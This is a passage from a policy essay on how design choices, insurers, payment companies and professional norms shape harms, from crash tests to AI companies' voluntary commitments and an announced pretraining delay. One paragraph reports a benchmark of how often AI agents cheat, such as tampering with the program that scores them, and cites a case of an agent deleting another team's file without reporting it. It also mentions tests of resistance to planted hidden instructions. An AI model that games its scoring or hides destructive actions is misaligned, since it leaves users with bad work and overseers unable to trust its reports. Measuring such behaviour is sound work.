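A technology's design can settle a political question without most people noticing that there was one, whereas a legislative ban is public. In *Saving Governance-By-Design*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2018) argue that governments and companies increasingly make policy through design, and that public institutions are badly equipped to control it. They describe four recurring problems. Technical fixes are often too broad and inflexible to balance competing interests. These fixes promote one or two values and neglect others, especially human rights. Agencies, legislatures and courts lack technical expertise. Decision-makers choose designs in private, or in ways that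 make the choices look inevitable.

Spam filters are a mild example. In 2022 researchers at North Carolina State University reported that during the 2020 American election, Gmail's filter had sent far more of the Republican candidates' emails to spam, while Outlook's and Yahoo's had sent somewhat more of the Democrats'. The researchers did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, and a filter that learns from complaints may only have learned which campaigns annoyed people. But fundraising emails matter in an election, and no public body had decided how a filter should treat them. The rule about undisputed criteria seemed to hold for spam filters because people agree about most spam, but they disagree about campaign emails.

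The consequences are more serious when a government orders the design. *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2018) traces the practice to the mid-1990s, when Congress required phone networks to build in police access to information about users. This put one value, law enforcement, into the equipment. In 2024, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into several US phone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. A wiretap law without a design requirement would have been less convenient for the police but would have left less for an intruder to find.

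Mulligan and Bamberger would still use design, but they recommend modest designs that people can change later, priority for human and public rights, regulators with broad authority and real technical skill, and open debate about the choices. Apple's prompt did not meet the last recommendation, because Apple alone decided what counted as tracking and excluded its own advertising. Developers had to accept this to keep selling to iPhone users. The same power made the prompt effective, since an app that defied Apple risked losing its place in the store. A gatekeeper can enforce a rule far better than most regulators, but it can also write the rule to suit itself. Dozens of small app stores would have had less power to abuse, but they would probably have done much less to reduce tracking.

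Let's Encrypt is a more reassuring case because it is a non-profit, its method is an open standard that competitors also use, and website owners who dislike it can get certificates elsewhere. But hundreds of millions of sites now rely on it, and a few browser makers decide which certificates to trust.

### Ordering companies to design a social problem away

Technical fixes work worst on problems that come mainly from how people treat each other. The historian Johnston (2018) concludes that engineering alone cannot solve modern social problems in the long run, because people have many different goals and keep changing them. Legislators can still be tempted to demand technical fixes for these problems.

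The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not take it up that year. The bill's "duty of care" would require social media companies to take reasonable care in designing their products to prevent harms to minors such as bullying, depression and eating disorders. Angel and Boyd (2024), in *Techno-legal Solutionism*, say the duty assumes that companies could remedy such harms by designing their products better, an assumption they call techno-legal solutionism. Such a law orders a company to find a technical solution, whether or not one exists. Angel and Boyd describe the result as "unrealizable at best" and sometimes harmful to the young people it should protect (quoted in Techdirt's *Politicians Are Using Kids As Props To Pass Terrible, Harmful Legislation*).

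By the Sarewitz–Nelson rules, bullying is a problem much more like teaching children to read than like vaccinating them. It often starts at school and continues online, so changing an app addresses only part of the cause. Two teenagers may use the same words as a joke or as an insult, so people will disagree about whether a design has reduced bullying. No existing technique reliably stops children being cruel to each other, in an app or anywhere else.

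Boyd also distinguishes harms from risks, in remarks in Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*. A harm has a cause that someone can be held accountable for, while a risk is a part of life that people learn to manage. Regulation can reduce some risks but not eliminate them, and it sometimes creates new ones. For example, a company that faces penalties if teenagers become depressed might delete every discussion of depression, including those where teenagers help each other.

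The critique goes too far if it implies that design hardly matters. A duty of reasonable care does not require eliminating bullying, and a measure that reduces a serious harm by a tenth can be well worth having. Seat belts, for example, save lives without making people better drivers. *Nerd Harder* (2025), which extends the argument to other child safety laws, accepts that design features can influence what happens to children online but denies that they determine it.

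Lawmakers could avoid much of the difficulty by naming the feature they want changed. For example, they could require apps to block messages from adult strangers to children's accounts by default. This setting closes one route to a known danger, engineers already know how to build it, and an inspector can check it in a few minutes. It only helps, however, if the company can tell which accounts belong to children. A general duty to prevent depression has none of these advantages, because a court would have to decide how much of a teenager's unhappiness came from the app, and the company would have to predict that decision before building it.

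## Pressure from customers, insurers and payment companies

A company may make its product less harmful, even if no law requires it, when the people or businesses it depends on would otherwise leave. App developers accepted Apple's tracking prompt because they needed to stay in its store. Customers, insurers who set the price of a policy, and payment companies that let a business take cards can apply similar pressure.

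### What customers need to know, suffer and be able to do

Market pressure reduces a harm when the people paying can see how harmful a product is, suffer from the harm themselves, and can go elsewhere. A restaurant that serves bad soup soon loses its customers because they taste the soup themselves and can eat somewhere else. A factory that pollutes a river may keep all its customers, because they live somewhere else and the pollution doesn't affect them.

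Economists sort products by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods, which people can judge before they pay, such as a shirt chosen for its colour, and experience goods, which they can judge only by using them, such as a meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may never learn. A driver who pays for a new gearbox seldom finds out whether the old one would have lasted. Most car owners never have a serious crash, and those who do can't tell how well another car would have protected them. For credence goods, somebody else has to test the product and publish the result before customers can apply pressure.

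Even if only some customers check safety ratings, they can be enough to make a carmaker build safer cars for all its buyers. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each, and a safer structure would add $100 to the cost of each car. The redesign would cost $10 million a year, so it is worth making if a bad safety rating would otherwise drive away more than 5,000 buyers, or 5%.

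Better information for customers does little when the harm falls on third parties, such as the people a telemarketer interrupts. Some customers care about strangers, but their concern puts much less pressure on a firm than harm to the customers themselves would.

### Crash tests and the untested side of the car

In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, began rating new cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor for how well they protect people in a crash. In 2012 it added a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such a crash often misses the main beams that would absorb the impact. At first about 10% of the cars were rated good and 40% poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Thirteen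 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating, according to Automotive Fleet's *iihs considers passenger side crash testing*.

Some manufacturers had improved only what the institute measured. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that were rated good on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there too. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they found different structures on the left and right of some of the SUVs, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap*. IIHS began testing the passenger side in 2017, and by 2023 nearly every car it tested was good on both sides. A rating, like a legal rule, can therefore lead companies to meet only its formal requirements, but a private tester can add a test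 without waiting for a legislature.

The institute's largest claim for its programme is that better-rated designs saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, calculated this for each year and each test as

*lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)*

where *D* is the number of deaths in that kind of crash, *E* is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated cars than in the rest, *G* is the share of rated cars on the road that are good, and *G₀* is that share at the start.

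| Test | Introduced | Lives saved | Lower death rate, belted | Lower death rate, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% of width | 1995 | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
| Front, 25%, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Front, 25%, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 | 3% | 16% |

The formula assumes that the share of good cars would never have risen without the tests. Suppose there are 1,000 deaths a year, good cars have a 20% lower death rate, and their share rises from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 195 lives saved. If the share would have reached 50% anyway, because of federal standards or engineering progress, the tests saved only about 98. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for this by limiting the analysis to cars with airbags and, for later models, electronic stability control, but they acknowledge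 that government tests and standards may have caused some of the improvement.

The death rates are also mostly unadjusted for who drives which car. An earlier IIHS study of the 2012 test adjusted for drivers' age and sex and for vehicle type and weight, and found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The newer estimate for the same test is 20% or more, even though it compares good cars with all the others and not just the worst. Part of the difference may come from counting deaths per registered car instead of per crash. The 48,352 figure is probably too high, but even a quarter of it would be a great success for a programme that cost insurers $600 million. The institute puts the benefit at almost 900 times that sum, but this leaves out what carmakers and their customers paid for the stronger cars.

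These ratings cover only people inside the car. The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated in 2014 that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of death by 47%. A buyer who wants to be safe therefore has a reason to choose a heavier car, which makes other people less safe. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022, while cars got much better at protecting their occupants. Heavier vehicles are one of several possible causes, but customers had little reason to demand designs safer for pedestrians.

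### Music piracy: warnings or a better offer

Customers can also leave a seller by taking the product without paying. In the 2000s millions of people copied music illegally, and record companies asked governments for stricter enforcement. In 2009 France passed a law that set up an agency known as HADOPI, which monitored file-sharing networks and sent warnings to the owners of internet connections used for piracy. After a third offence it could refer the owner to a court, which could fine them up to €1,500 and, until 2013, suspend the connection.

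Brett Danaher and colleagues compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in other European countries. In their 2014 study, French sales rose about 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums, relative to the other countries, as people became aware of France's anti-piracy law. Sales rose more for heavily pirated genres, such as rap, which supports the idea that the law caused the increase. But the increase began before the agency enforcing the law sent its first warning in October 2010, so publicity seems to have caused much of it.

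Michael Arnold and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion the same year. In a survey of about 2,000 French internet users, they found that the law had not deterred piracy, and that people who knew many other pirates tended to switch to channels the agency did not monitor, such as direct downloads. Both studies could be right if casual pirates started buying songs while committed ones switched to unmonitored channels. The agency cost about €82 million over its first decade, and its cases produced about €87,000 in fines, according to figures reported in 2020. The fines were never meant to pay for the agency, but its cost matters when there is a cheaper way to get the same result.

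Streaming services such as Spotify offered nearly all popular music in one place, for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. In Norway, surveys by the polling company Ipsos suggested that illegal copying fell from about 1.2 billion songs in 2008 to 210 million in 2012 as streaming spread, but the surveys had no comparison group. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel provided better evidence that Spotify displaced both piracy and legal purchases. They estimated that 137 streams replaced one sale. At $0.007 per stream, the industry earned about $0.96 from those streams, slightly more than the $0.82 it lost from the sale.

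Streaming probably reduced piracy more than the French law did, though nobody has compared the two directly. Streaming gave pirates something they preferred, so they had no reason to evade it. It still needed copyright law, because Spotify would not otherwise have had to pay anyone. The same approach has been less successful for films and television, where a viewer may need several subscriptions to see everything. Visits to piracy sites of all kinds rose from about 130 billion in 2020 to 216 billion in 2024, according to MUSO, a company that sells piracy data.

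### Insurers and the price of risk

Liability creates much of the demand for insurance, and insurers can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a data breach costing €1 million. Its expected loss is €20,000 a year, and the insurer charges that plus a margin. A security measure that halves the risk should lower the premium by about €10,000, so the company will buy it if it costs less than that. This works only if the insurer can tell which companies have the measure. Otherwise, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and both have less reason to take care than if they were uninsured, an effect economists call moral hazard.

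Insurers priced the risk of leaking underground fuel tanks. US federal law requires petrol station owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up, and many states ran funds that covered the cost regardless of the tanks' condition. Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or badly protected tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. It helps insurers price the risk that an inspector can easily establish a tank's age and construction, and that tanks change little from year to year.

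Cyber insurance has been harder to price. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators and reported in 2019 that many insurers set prices mainly by a company's size and industry, and some charged a flat rate. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than governments and businesses had hoped.

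Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Cyber insurance prices in the United States rose by 130% in the year to the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh, and many insurers began to refuse companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The share of premiums that American insurers paid out on stand-alone cyber policies then fell from about two thirds in 2021 to under half in 2022. This fall may reflect higher prices rather than better security, because the share paid out halves if prices double and claims stay the same. Insurers probably persuaded many companies to adopt basic protections, but how many attacks this prevented is unknown.

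Insurers can also exclude a risk. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude certain catastrophic attacks backed by governments. The insured company then bears the whole loss from an excluded attack, which may make it more careful. But if the company could never pay for such a loss, the exclusion just leaves the victims without compensation.

Insurers have responded to AI with both exclusions and new cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which would remove cover for almost any claim connected with AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. Armilla, a start-up, instead began selling cover through Lloyd's in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example,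 a policy might pay if a chatbot's answers were 95% accurate when the policy began but only 85% accurate later.

Armilla's approach could improve safety, because the insurer has to test the system before it can set a price. A company can't learn from a blanket exclusion which systems are dangerous. Insurers have little claims history to work from. They also rely on most customers not making claims at the same time, but thousands of customers may use the same popular model, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once.

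### Cut off by a payment company or an app store

Payment companies can act much faster than insurers or courts. On 4 December 2020 *The New York Times* published a column by Nicholas Kristof about videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Within a week Visa and Mastercard had stopped processing payments on the site, and Mastercard said it had confirmed that the site carried unlawful material. On 14 December Pornhub suspended every video from unverified users, most of the more than 13 million on the site, and no prosecution or new law had produced a comparable change.

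This pressure was effective but crude. Nobody knows what share of the videos was illegal, and a large majority may have been lawful. Performers who had verified their identity and broken no rules also lost income when customers could no longer pay by card. App stores have had similar effects. Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its store in November 2018 because of child abuse images, and within weeks Tumblr banned nearly all adult content, using software that also flagged innocent pictures.

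In July 2025 a campaign aimed at payment companies mostly harmed lawful material. Collective Shout, an Australian group, urged the companies to stop serving two online game stores, Steam and itch.io, over games that depicted rape and incest. Steam removed some games and banned content that might break its payment processors' rules. The much smaller itch.io hid all its adult works from search, whatever their subject, while it reviewed them, and later restored many of the free ones. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. A developer whose lawful game had disappeared had no obvious place to appeal, because each company attributed the decision to another.

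Payment companies have a reason to remove too much. Suppose a card network earns $100,000 a year from a game store and faces a 2% chance of a scandal there that would cost it $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so the network gains by dropping the store even if nearly everything on sale is lawful. The store can't go elsewhere, because few customers will pay without a card and two networks handle most card payments in the West. A court would have to hear the developer and give reasons. Payment companies could offer something similar by publishing specific rules, naming who made each decision and letting sellers contest it. This would slow them down a little, but a network could still suspend payments at once for material such as child abuse and hear the appeal afterwards.

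### Do buyers choose safer AI?

Users of AI assistants can switch fairly easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that only 17.6% relied on a single platform. Users can also react quickly when a company's conduct is in the news. In February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. Claude became the most popular app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual daily rate, and that OpenAI's chief executive said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance.

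A fourfold rise in uninstalls can still involve few users. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls an app each day, four in 1,000 would have done so that day. By June, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58% of American users and Claude for 7%, according to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 people.

Customers react much less to what they cannot see. In the same survey, more than 80% were worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Asked to choose between hypothetical plans, people would pay about $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. Zou concludes that people lack information more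 than concern, because those who knew the training policy used more privacy tools. But people who care about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy. Some buyers do not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of AI models and found that what they sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official model on only about half of a set of medical exam questions.

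Some harmful traits are pleasant, so customers are a poor check on them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether people want models that flatter them more than current ones do. Participants found a more flattering version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so competition is not obviously pushing companies towards more flattery. But this could also be because companies have already found the amount of flattery people like, which may be more than is good for them.

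Businesses that give AI agents real work would find it useful to know how often an agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

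Like a crash rating, this figure gives buyers information they could hardly get for themselves. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to the same developers. Small differences may be due to chance, since the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1% but could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Buyers also have to know which danger matters. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers, and that two of them gave way in only 2.3% and 2.5% of cases.

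Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that developers will compete on safety as they do on ability. There is no evidence yet that buyers act on the cheating rates, which had been public for only a few days by early December. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* found that corporate buyers of AI agents call security credentials a priority, but they may still choose the cheapest or most capable model. A convincing test would compare a model's sales to businesses before and after a bad score, or check whether developers retrain models that score badly, the way carmakers redesigned their cars.

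Buyers have good reason to care whether an AI agent cheats, because cheating leaves them with bad work. They have much less reason to care how well a model's safeguards withstand people seeking help with biological weapons, which Gray Swan also measures. A company that uses AI to write invoices loses nothing if the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it may even prefer looser safeguards if they block fewer of its own requests.

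## Professional norms and voluntary commitments

Even when customers have no reason to object to a harm, a company's engineers, its rivals and other experts may. Norms work through the approval and blame of people like these, and they have stopped scientists from running experiments they badly wanted to run. They have also let polluting companies look responsible without polluting much less.

### When norms hold

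The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, for *Order without Law* (1991). Cattle often wandered onto other people's land, and the law on who should pay for the damage differed between parts of the county. Residents mostly misunderstood the law and ignored it. Throughout the county, they expected owners to control their cattle and put right any damage. Hardly anyone sued a neighbour who broke this rule. Residents would first complain by phone, then tell other people, and in a bad case drive the animals somewhere inconvenient for the owner.

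Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that serve their members well. He called a group close-knit if its members all have some power over each other and news of bad behaviour spreads easily among them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached similar conclusions in *Governing the Commons* (1990) about people who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation system. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers had fought over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they began to draw lots each September for starting places, and each boat then moved along one place a day. Anyone who took a good place out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was that morning. Ostrom found that arrangements like this lasted when membership was clear, members could help change the rules, monitors answered to the members, and penalties started small.

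Together, the two books suggest that a norm is likely to hold in a small group whose members keep dealing with each other, can see what the others do, and can punish a cheat with little loss to themselves. Suppose a rancher saves $300 by not mending a fence, but neighbours who notice will refuse favours worth $200 a year. If they are sure to notice and the rancher will stay for five more years, neglecting the fence costs $1,000 and isn't worth it. If they have only a one-in-five chance of noticing, the expected loss is $200, so the rancher leaves the fence broken. A rancher who is moving away in a year would also leave it broken, because even if the neighbours are sure to notice, the loss is only $200.

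Even a norm that people follow may do nothing for outsiders. Ellickson found that nineteenth-century whalers had good rules for deciding which ship owned a harpooned whale. The rules prevented fights between crews but gave nobody a reason to leave whales alive.

### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one species into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments with DNA from animal viruses. They could not enforce the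 request, but Berg later said that everyone had complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Scientists could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and nobody was to attempt the most dangerous experiments.

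The conditions for a norm were nearly ideal. Few laboratories had the skill to do the work, and their leaders reviewed each other's papers and grant applications. Scientists also gain little from experiments they don't publish, and publication would have exposed any breach. Waiting was a small sacrifice because the pause lasted only about seven months and hardly any companies were involved yet.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, soon reinforced the norm. In 1976 it made similar rules a condition of its grants. The next year, a journalist revealed that a team at the University of California, San Francisco had used a DNA carrier before the NIH approved it. The team had destroyed the material and started again, but had not told the public. By then several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value.

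No one knows whether the 1974 voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments prevented any harm. Most of the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared, and the NIH soon began to relax its rules. But scientists didn't know that in 1974, and finding out was worth a few months' delay.

### A deadline for fixing software

A person who finds a security flaw in a program can tell the maker privately, but the maker may then do nothing. Telling everyone at once puts pressure on the maker but also helps criminals. Under a norm called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and sets a date for going public. Since 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has generally given makers 90 days.

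Someone who finds a software flaw can punish the maker simply by publishing the flaw. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosure made a software maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Some of that improvement probably had other causes, such as better systems for delivering updates.

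The norm works less well on the people who find security flaws. Many of them want public credit, which gives them a reason to follow it, but they can earn much more by selling a flaw in secret. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without the owner doing anything. Sellers who stay anonymous also avoid being shamed for breaking the norm. Researchers who do follow it need some legal protection, because software makers have threatened to sue them. The US Justice Department did not adopt a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research until 2022.

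### Age ratings for video games

In December 1993, US senators held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to legislate if the industry did not rate its own games. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board the following year. An "M" rating means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over. No federal law stops a shop from selling an M-rated game to a child, so enforcement depends on shops choosing to check buyers' ages.

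The FTC tested them by sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops and cinemas without an adult. The table shows how many managed to buy.

| Year published | M-rated games | Music with a parental warning | Tickets for R-rated films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 85% | 46% |
| 2001 | 78% | 90% | 48% |
| 2003 | 69% | 83% | 36% |
| 2006 | 42% | 76% | 39% |
| 2008 | 20% | 56% | 35% |
| 2011 | 13% | 64% | 33% |
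| 2013 | 13% | 47% | 24% |

Shops started out equally strict about games and music, then became much stricter about games. Music is an imperfect comparison because its label warns parents without setting a minimum age, so shops had promised less. But a general change in how shops treat teenagers can't explain such a wide gap.

Console makers would not license a game that the rating board had not rated, and large retailers would not stock one. In 2005, after players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the board changed the game's rating to adults only. Large retailers withdrew it, and the publisher put the cost of returned copies at about $25 million. The FTC's undercover shoppers also showed which retailers were careless about ratings. The state therefore monitored retailers but left the rule and the punishment to the industry.

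The tests covered only shops, so they provide little evidence about children who now download games. They also did not measure whether violent games harm children, which researchers still dispute.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The next year, Canadian chemical makers started a safety programme called Responsible Care. The main American chemical trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accidents.

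Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so they could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each factory's releases from its size and line of business, and scored the factory on the difference between its predicted and actual releases. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

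Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data missed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this and still found in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But they also estimated that it cut accidents by 69%, so the programme was more than a publicity exercise. Companies have more reason to prevent accidents than pollution, because an explosion damages their own plant and attracts publicity, whereas gradual pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may never notice.

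The association could have expelled members that ignored the pollution codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade, and it did not require outside certification until the 2000s. Companies could benefit from the programme's good reputation just by joining, even if they polluted heavily, so they gained little by doing more than their rivals.

### Do Not Track

From 2011, Firefox users could turn on a setting called Do Not Track, which made the browser include a request not to be tracked in everything it sent. Other browsers soon copied it. The setting blocked nothing, so it worked only if a website's operator chose to comply.

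At a White House event in February 2012, advertising trade groups promised to respect Do Not Track, a browser signal that a user does not want to be tracked. A few months later Microsoft announced that its next browser would switch the signal on by default. Advertisers replied that a default signal would not reflect a user's choice, and that they would ignore it. The group writing the technical standard could not agree on what counted as tracking. The main advertising alliance left in 2013, and the group closed in 2019. That year Apple removed the setting from its browser because trackers could use the signal to help recognise a device.

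Do Not Track failed every condition for a stable norm. It depended on huge numbers of websites and advertising companies, many of which had never dealt with each other. They did the tracking on their own servers, where outsiders couldn't see it. A company that ignored the signal kept the income from tracking and faced no punishment.

California later gave legal force to a very similar signal, the Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. The technology had barely changed, so the legal duty probably made the difference. The browser signal that European governments have removed from their draft law would have come with such a duty.

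### The threat of a law

Both the games industry and the advertisers made their promises while politicians were threatening them with something worse. Suppose a law would cost an industry $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing if the industry does nothing, but only a 10% chance if the industry polices itself. Self-regulation then saves an expected $40 million, so the industry gains from any programme that costs less than that. If the chances fall to 5% and 1%, the expected saving is only $4 million.

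In 2000, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published evidence of this effect. American factories cut their toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and where companies therefore had more reason to expect strict rules. Those companies may also have been responding to local customers or employees.

The threat of legislation gives the industry as a whole a reason to act, but each company would rather leave the work to its rivals. A trade association therefore needs some way to punish members, which Responsible Care lacked. Lawmakers also have to judge whether a programme is worth accepting in place of a law. If its only effect is that they drop a good bill, the public is worse off than if the industry had done nothing.

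The advertising alliance withdrew from the Do Not Track talks after several bills on the subject had stalled in Congress. Shops, by contrast, kept checking the ages of people buying games after the threat of legislation had mostly gone. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children, which made a similar law elsewhere very unlikely to survive. In the FTC's next test, teenagers found it no easier to buy M-rated games than before. By then checkout systems prompted staff to ask for identification, so checking took little effort, and console makers and large retailers had their own reasons to keep the system.

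### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Their commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric covering the eight commitments, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

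The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places when companies were scored on their voluntary commitments, with at least 60% each. That fits the idea that norms work better in small groups, although these are also some of the richest companies, with the most staff to write safety reports. A low score may mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little, especially on security, where companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. Apple also joined a year after the first seven companies, so it had less time to act. But the government had created no way to check what the companies did, and much of the wording was so vague that it was hard to tell what would count as keeping a promise.

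The commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. But President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025. The study scored companies only once, so it cannot show whether they did less as the threat of regulation faded.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for each developer to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. These promises are more specific than many of those made in 2023. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so outsiders may never hear about a failure.

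The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some threat of a law remains. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

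### Slowing down alone

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and many of their staff fear that progress will move faster than safety work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do.

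On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

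Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic paused one training run and continued the rest of its research. It leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which the company says was the purpose of the delay. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, that benefit will be worth more than a postponement of two or three days.

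Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. There are two sets of estimates of how much time such waiting periods would gain.

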